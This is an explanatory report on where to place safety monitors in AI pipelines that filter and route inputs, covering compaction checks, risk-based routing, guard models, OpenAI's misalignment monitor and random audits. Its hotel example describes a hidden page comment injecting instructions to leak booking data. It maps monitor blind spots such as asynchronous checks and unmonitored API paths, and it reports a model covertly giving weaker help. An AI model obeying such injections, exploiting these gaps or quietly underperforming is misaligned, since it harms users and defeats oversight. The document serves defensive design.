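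Outside evaluators couldn't always tell whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 had produced an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that Claude Code recorded a switch between models in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to tell the two apart. Through the API, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on the fallback.

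The scoring method could greatly change a result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% with fallback answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The model ranked second under the first method and 94th under the second. If Fable 5's own answers were the same in both counts, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. But Fable 5's scores on Vals AI's overall index were 75.14% and 74.92%, so an evaluator who looked only at the index would hardly have noticed the effect of the scoring method.

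Other evaluators reported different mixtures. Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers, which were used on about 8% of the tasks in its index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

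A score that includes fallback answers measures what users of the whole service get, while a score on only the tasks that never triggered a fallback measures the stronger model, though only on topics that don't trigger the classifiers. Both scores soon go out of date if the company keeps adjusting its classifiers, as Anthropic did in August.

Safety tests have the same problem. If an evaluator sends harmful requests to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 responds to them, the refusal rate partly reflects Opus's behavior. Karne's method, which measures a monitor's recall on requests that the acting model would answer, also requires knowing which model is acting. In its own cybersecurity tests of Fable 5, Anthropic avoided this problem by having the system block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus.

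### What users are told now

People who use Anthropic's apps now see a notice when the model changes and a label showing which model wrote the response. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays with the fallback model unless the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

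One of Fable 5's restrictions was hidden at first. According to its system card, the model would give deliberately weaker help with some advanced AI development without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers and developers objected, the company apologized and said it would make the restriction visible. Its help page now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among the topics that trigger visible fallbacks.

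Automatic switching is off by default for companies that build products on Anthropic's API. A blocked request returns the standard web code for success, 200, along with a stop reason, so software that checks only the code could treat the block as a completed answer. A company that turns on automatic switching has to record which model replied, and its customers will learn of the switch only if the company tells them.

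## Where to place checks when inputs are filtered and routed

Few operators can afford to run a strong monitor at every point in a pipeline. Where they place the monitor determines how much evidence it gets and whether its alarm comes in time. The table compares seven positions, assuming the pipeline waits for the monitor's verdict wherever possible.

| Position | What the monitor sees | What it cannot see | Cost | Can it still prevent harm? |
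|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the raw input | Everything that arrived, including markup and hidden text | Errors that later steps introduce, and anything the acting model does | High, since it reads text that cleaning would remove | Yes |
| After cleaning | The shortened text | Whatever cleaning removed | Lower, with about a fifth as many tokens for Cloudflare's post | Yes, if the acting model reads the same text |
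| After routing | The shortened text and the choice of model | Removed text, and anything the agent fetches later | Same as after cleaning, or almost nothing for an activation probe | Yes, and it can also change the model |
| On each tool result | Pages, emails and files as the agent receives them | Evidence spread over several results, unless it keeps the history | Grows with the number of tool calls | Yes, if it runs before the acting model reads the result |
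| On input and output together | The request and the answer so far | Removed text | High, since it reads both | Partly, since it can stop only the rest of an answer |
| Before an action | The proposed tool call and any context the operator supplies | Harm in a written answer, and false facts behind a reasonable action | Low if it covers only consequential actions | Yes, and this is the last chance |
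| On stored records | Whole sessions, and patterns across users | Anything that nobody saved | Adjustable, since the operator can read a sample | Not in that case, but it can prevent repeats |

### The seven positions in the hotel example

Suppose the hotel's page has a hidden comment meant to make the assistant email the traveler's booking details to a stranger. The acting model gets the full page, but the monitor placed after cleaning gets only the displayed text and finds nothing wrong. A monitor on the raw page, or on the page as a tool result, could flag the comment before any model reads it. If the comment gets through, a check before the assistant acts could still catch the email, because the traveler never mentioned the recipient's address. That is suspicious even if the check can't see the page. A review of stored records might reveal the leak the next day, too late for this traveler,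 but the operator could then block the page for everyone else.

The action check does worse when the harm comes from a false fact. Suppose a small model summarizes the page, follows an instruction hidden there and reports that cancellation is free, when it costs $200. The acting model then drafts an ordinary cancellation email, as the traveler asked, so a monitor that reads only the request and the email would approve it. A monitor that reads the summary would probably approve it too, because many hotels offer free cancellation. Only a monitor or reviewer with a copy of the original page could notice that the summary contradicts it.

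Even when the page is harmless, compaction may drop the traveler's request to check back before canceling. No check on the page would help then, but an action check that receives the original messages could still block the email. The operator therefore has to decide what each monitor receives as well as where to place it.

### Raw or processed input

A check on the raw page can use all the evidence, and it covers every model that later receives part of the page, including a summarizer. It also doesn't depend on the cleaning rules, which engineers may change without telling the people who run the monitor.

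Cost is the usual objection to checking raw pages, and it depends mostly on the monitor's size. If pages are the length of Cloudflare's post, GPT-6 Luna could read a million raw pages for $1,618 or a million cleaned ones for $315. If GPT-6 Astra is the acting model and reads the cleaned pages for $31,500, checking the raw pages with Luna adds about 5% to the input bill. Using Astra as the monitor would add $161,800, more than five times the acting model's input cost.

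Small monitors have a different problem on raw pages, where they raise more false alarms. A classifier with a 512-token window has to split the raw version of that post into 32 pieces and the cleaned version into seven. At a false-positive rate of 1% per piece, and with independent errors, it would flag 27.5% of harmless pages that size in raw form and 6.8% after cleaning. Markup can make this worse. In Liu's tests, PIGuard flagged over four times as many harmless README passages with markup as without it. Some of the correct alarms would also be for injections that cleaning would have removed anyway.

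Checking the processed text avoids these problems, but only while the monitor and the acting model get the same version. That can change by accident. Suppose engineers find that the acting model misreads Markdown tables, so they go back to giving it HTML. If nobody changes the monitor's input, the monitor will keep checking the Markdown, and its alarm rate may look normal. An operator can prevent this by having one component prepare the text and pass the same copy to both.

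On balance, the best place for the main input check is after the last change to the text, directly before a model reads it. A pipeline with a summarizer has two such places, because the summarizer reads the page and the acting model reads the summary.

For an agent that can send emails or spend money, the next check to pay for is one that runs before it acts. The traveler's request and the drafted email might total 500 tokens. Reading them would cost half a cent at Astra's input price, compared with about three cents for the cleaned page and 16 cents for the raw one. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, judging actions also worked much better than judging only incoming messages.

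It is harder to decide whether this monitor should also get the page. It would need the page to detect that cancellation isn't free, but hostile text on the page could then influence its verdict. Anthropic leaves fetched pages out of the action check in Claude Code for this reason. An operator could instead ask the traveler to confirm the terms before the email goes out, but this protects the traveler only if the confirmation message quotes the page and not the false summary.

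### Checking compressed context at four stages

Compaction needs its own checks, because the summary replaces the user's instructions for the rest of the session. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) proposes turning a conversation into a list of commitments before shortening it. A commitment is anything whose loss could make a later answer wrong, such as a limit, a decision or a safety rule. Each gets a record with its source sentence, a confidence score and a rating of how much its loss would matter.

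Their proposal, published in May 2026, applies safety checks to four versions of the context:

- the original conversation
- the extracted commitments
- the compressed text
- a reconstruction of the commitments from the compressed text

If confidence is low, the system falls back on the source text. The suggested score is

confidence = 0.30 × source + 0.25 × agreement + 0.20 × reconstruction + 0.15 × format + 0.10 × cue

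Each term ranges from 0 to 1. The terms measure whether an exact passage supports the commitment, whether independent extractors agree on it, whether it survives reconstruction, whether its record has a valid format, and whether the source contains an obvious cue such as a number or a negation.

Suppose the traveler wrote "don't cancel without asking me." The sentence supports the commitment, contains a negation and produces a valid record, but a second extractor misses it and the reconstruction leaves it out. The score is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55. Because this is below 0.70, the system adds the original sentence to the compressed text. If the score were below 0.50, the system would keep the whole message, provided the commitment was important enough. The system keeps the source text of anything that a classifier, a policy scan or a person has marked as related to safety, whatever its score.

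Trukhina and Vashkelis acknowledge a gap in the fallback. If the extractor misses a commitment altogether, there is no record to score, so nothing triggers the fallback. The check on the original conversation might still catch the omission, but only if it looks for commitments of that kind.

Trukhina and Vashkelis tested the compression on a small scale but did not test the safety rules. In five cases with 12 to 15 commitments each, a free summary kept 61% of the commitments and cut the length by 68%. A carefully structured summary kept all of them but cut the length by only 24%. They wrote and scored the summaries themselves, and they describe the test as a design probe. Their weights and thresholds are illustrative. Copying the rules back into the session after each compaction has better support, since Chen measured its effect on violations.

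### Routing by the severity of a mistake

A cost router usually asks how hard a request is. In November 2026, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, proposed that it should also ask how much harm a wrong answer would do. They calculate the expected cost of a request as

expected cost = first answer + expected retries + expected human review + Σ pₖLₖ

where pₖ is the chance of failure k and Lₖ is the damage it does.

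Two questions about the hotel can look equally easy. One might be about breakfast hours, where a wrong answer does perhaps five cents of damage. The other might lead to a cancellation, where a mistake loses a $400 booking. This example assumes that Luna gets one in 1,000 of these requests wrong and Astra one in 10,000, that both read the cleaned page, and that output, retries and review cost nothing.

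| Request | Expected cost with Luna | Expected cost with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast hours | $0.0004 | $0.0315 |
| Cancellation | $0.4003 | $0.0715 |

Luna is the better choice for the request about breakfast hours, but for the cancellation it costs more than five times as much as Astra, counting the cost of mistakes. A router that sorts requests only by difficulty would send both to Luna.

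Some harms, such as a severe medical error or the exposure of sensitive personal data, have no defensible price. Abbas and colleagues leave these out of the cost total and set a maximum probability for each. A system that exceeds a limit is unacceptable however much money it saves. They want the limits to hold for every affected group, because an average can hide a much higher failure rate for some people.

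They also want the system to escalate after a model has drafted an answer, for example when sources conflict or a verifier's result is uncertain. This partly makes up for choosing a model before the hotel's page arrives, because a stronger model or a person can take over if the page contradicts the draft. For irreversible actions, they recommend a separate check before execution, so an assistant might be free to explain a refund but need to pass the check before issuing one.

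*RADE* is a conceptual paper, and Abbas and colleagues tested none of this. Their routing rule depends on severity estimates that may be wrong. They point out that a router can predict average answer quality well and still send the most dangerous cases to the cheap model.

They also warn that a system near capacity may cut context short or turn off a verifier. An operator who tests the pipeline only at quiet times would miss this.

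### Recording the inputs that a monitor rejects

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model at Uber that reads each request before a customer-facing agent does, and each reply before the customer does, and decides whether the text fits the agent's intended job. The system immediately rejects any prompt to the guard model longer than 4,096 tokens, which saves computing time and keeps delays predictable, and it counts these rejections. Of 23,738 prompts from real traffic, 2.1%, or about 500, were over the limit.

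The count measures how much of Uber's traffic its guard model does not read. What happens to those requests next matters just as much, because they would go through unchecked if an agent handled them anyway. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful inputs it reads but never reads the longest 2.1% of all inputs. Its recall falls to 88.1% if harmful inputs are as likely as others to exceed the length limit, and to 72% if a fifth of them exceed it. The share of traffic rejected is therefore a poor estimate of the share of harmful inputs missed, and an operator has to examine some of the rejected inputs to get a better one.

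A useful record would contain the input's length, why the input was rejected or its check skipped, and whether the acting model still received it. None of this requires saving the input's text.

Uber's system has been tested more than either of the two proposals. On one processor, the guard model returned nine out of ten verdicts within about 61 milliseconds at every load up to 50 requests per second. Pal and colleagues report that in production it wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. They did not test whether the rejected inputs are more dangerous than others.

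The guard model also doesn't inspect an agent's intermediate tool calls, and Pal and colleagues didn't evaluate indirect prompt injection. In the hotel example, the guard model would check the traveler's request and the assistant's final reply, but not the web page or the email.

### What OpenAI monitors on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses checks at several of the seven positions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for misalignment, which here means an agent acting outside the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or deleting something the user wanted to keep. The monitor reads the conversation's inputs and outputs, as well as the agent's actions and written reasoning.

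OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had added this monitoring to "all tool-using inference involved in our external deployment of Astra," and that the monitoring uses significant computing power. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that coverage depends on how a developer connects to the model.

| Where the request comes from | Monitored? | Can the system stop the conversation? |
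|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with saved reasoning, a WebSocket connection or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with none of these | Yes | No, but developers can set up alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

The three features in the second row let OpenAI recognize that several requests belong to one conversation. Without them, the monitor can't connect the requests into a complete record. A developer who sends each step as a separate request therefore gets weaker protection.

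The gap in the last row is consistent with the announcement. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, so requests through Chat Completions involve no tool use. OpenAI's other safety checks still apply to those requests. OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* is narrower and lists only the requests in the second row as monitored in the Responses API. On either account, a developer whose requests fall in the third row should not expect an automatic stop.

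The monitor also works asynchronously, so the agent carries on while the monitor reads. In the hotel example, the agent could send the email before the monitor raises the alarm. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo earlier actions, and OpenAI advises developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. Developers also have to make their software stop sending actions when it receives the error message.

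OpenAI complements its misalignment monitor, which reads more of the record but may act too late, with checks that can act sooner. In Codex, Auto-review uses a second model to check certain commands before they run. For biological, chemical and cyber risks, activation probes can pause an answer while another monitor assesses whether it is harmful. OpenAI may later review the accounts of users who trigger enough alarms.

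OpenAI's monitor can read only what reaches OpenAI, so if a travel company cleans the hotel's page on its own servers, the monitor gets the cleaned version. Routing can also affect coverage. The help page describes the monitor as a system for Astra models, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 predecessors. A company whose cost router sends easy requests to Luna should check whether the misalignment monitor covers those requests.

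OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misaligned behavior. It also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did, so the monitor's access to actions now matters more.

### Auditing a sample of raw inputs

An operator who can't check every raw input can save a random sample and compare it with what the monitors received. If a problem affects a share p of inputs, the chance of finding at least one case among n random samples is

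1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a problem that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the operator needs about 30,000 samples. The table shows how this number grows as the problem becomes rarer, and what it costs to have a model read the samples if each is as long as Cloudflare's post in HTML.

| Problem occurs once in | Samples needed | Cost with Luna | Cost with Astra |
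|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs | 2,995 | $5 | $485 |
| 10,000 inputs | 29,956 | $48 | $4,847 |
| 100,000 inputs | 299,572 | $485 | $48,471 |

Human review would cost far more. At one minute per page, 30,000 pages would take 500 hours. An operator could instead run the same monitor on the raw and processed versions of each sample and have people read only the samples where the verdicts differ. This would catch cases that the monitor misses only after processing, but not cases that it misses in both versions.

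A reviewer or monitor may not recognize a case that appears in the sample. If they recognize 80% of cases, the operator needs about 37,400 samples for a 95% chance of detecting one. A single case is also weak evidence of how common the problem is. If a perfect review of 30,000 samples finds nothing, the operator can be fairly confident that the problem affects fewer than one input in 10,000, but it may still affect hundreds of people on a large service.

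Random audits are better at finding faults in the pipeline than at finding rare attacks. They would quickly reveal a cleaning rule that deletes every table. Khodayari and colleagues found injections at about one web address in 124,000, so an operator would need to fetch about 370,000 random pages from the same collection to have a 95% chance of finding an injection. The operator can make audits more useful by oversampling inputs that a monitor rejected, skipped or read only in part. If these make up 2.1% of traffic, as at Uber, a random sample of 30,000 inputs would include only about 630 of them.

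The pipeline has to save the sample when the input arrives, before any cleaning. Fetching the page again may not work because pages change, as Khodayari and colleagues found when they reloaded theirs.

Keeping raw inputs puts privacy at risk. They can include private emails, medical documents and passwords, some of which cleaning would have removed. Even a 0.3% sample of ten million requests contains 30,000 requests, and could expose thousands of people if someone stole it. Abbas and colleagues treat privacy as a fixed limit on how much private data a system may keep, which the operator can't exceed to improve performance. At Uber, Pal and colleagues keep only a sample of the content they need for debugging and improvement. They minimize or redact it, restrict access and delete it on a schedule.

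Redaction can remove evidence too. If it replaces every email address with a placeholder, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the assistant wrote to the hotel or to a stranger. Some customers also require the provider to keep no data. OpenAI honors such agreements for Astra, and its alerts to these customers may omit the reason. Unless the customer has kept its own record of the page and the email, nobody may be able to work out what went wrong.
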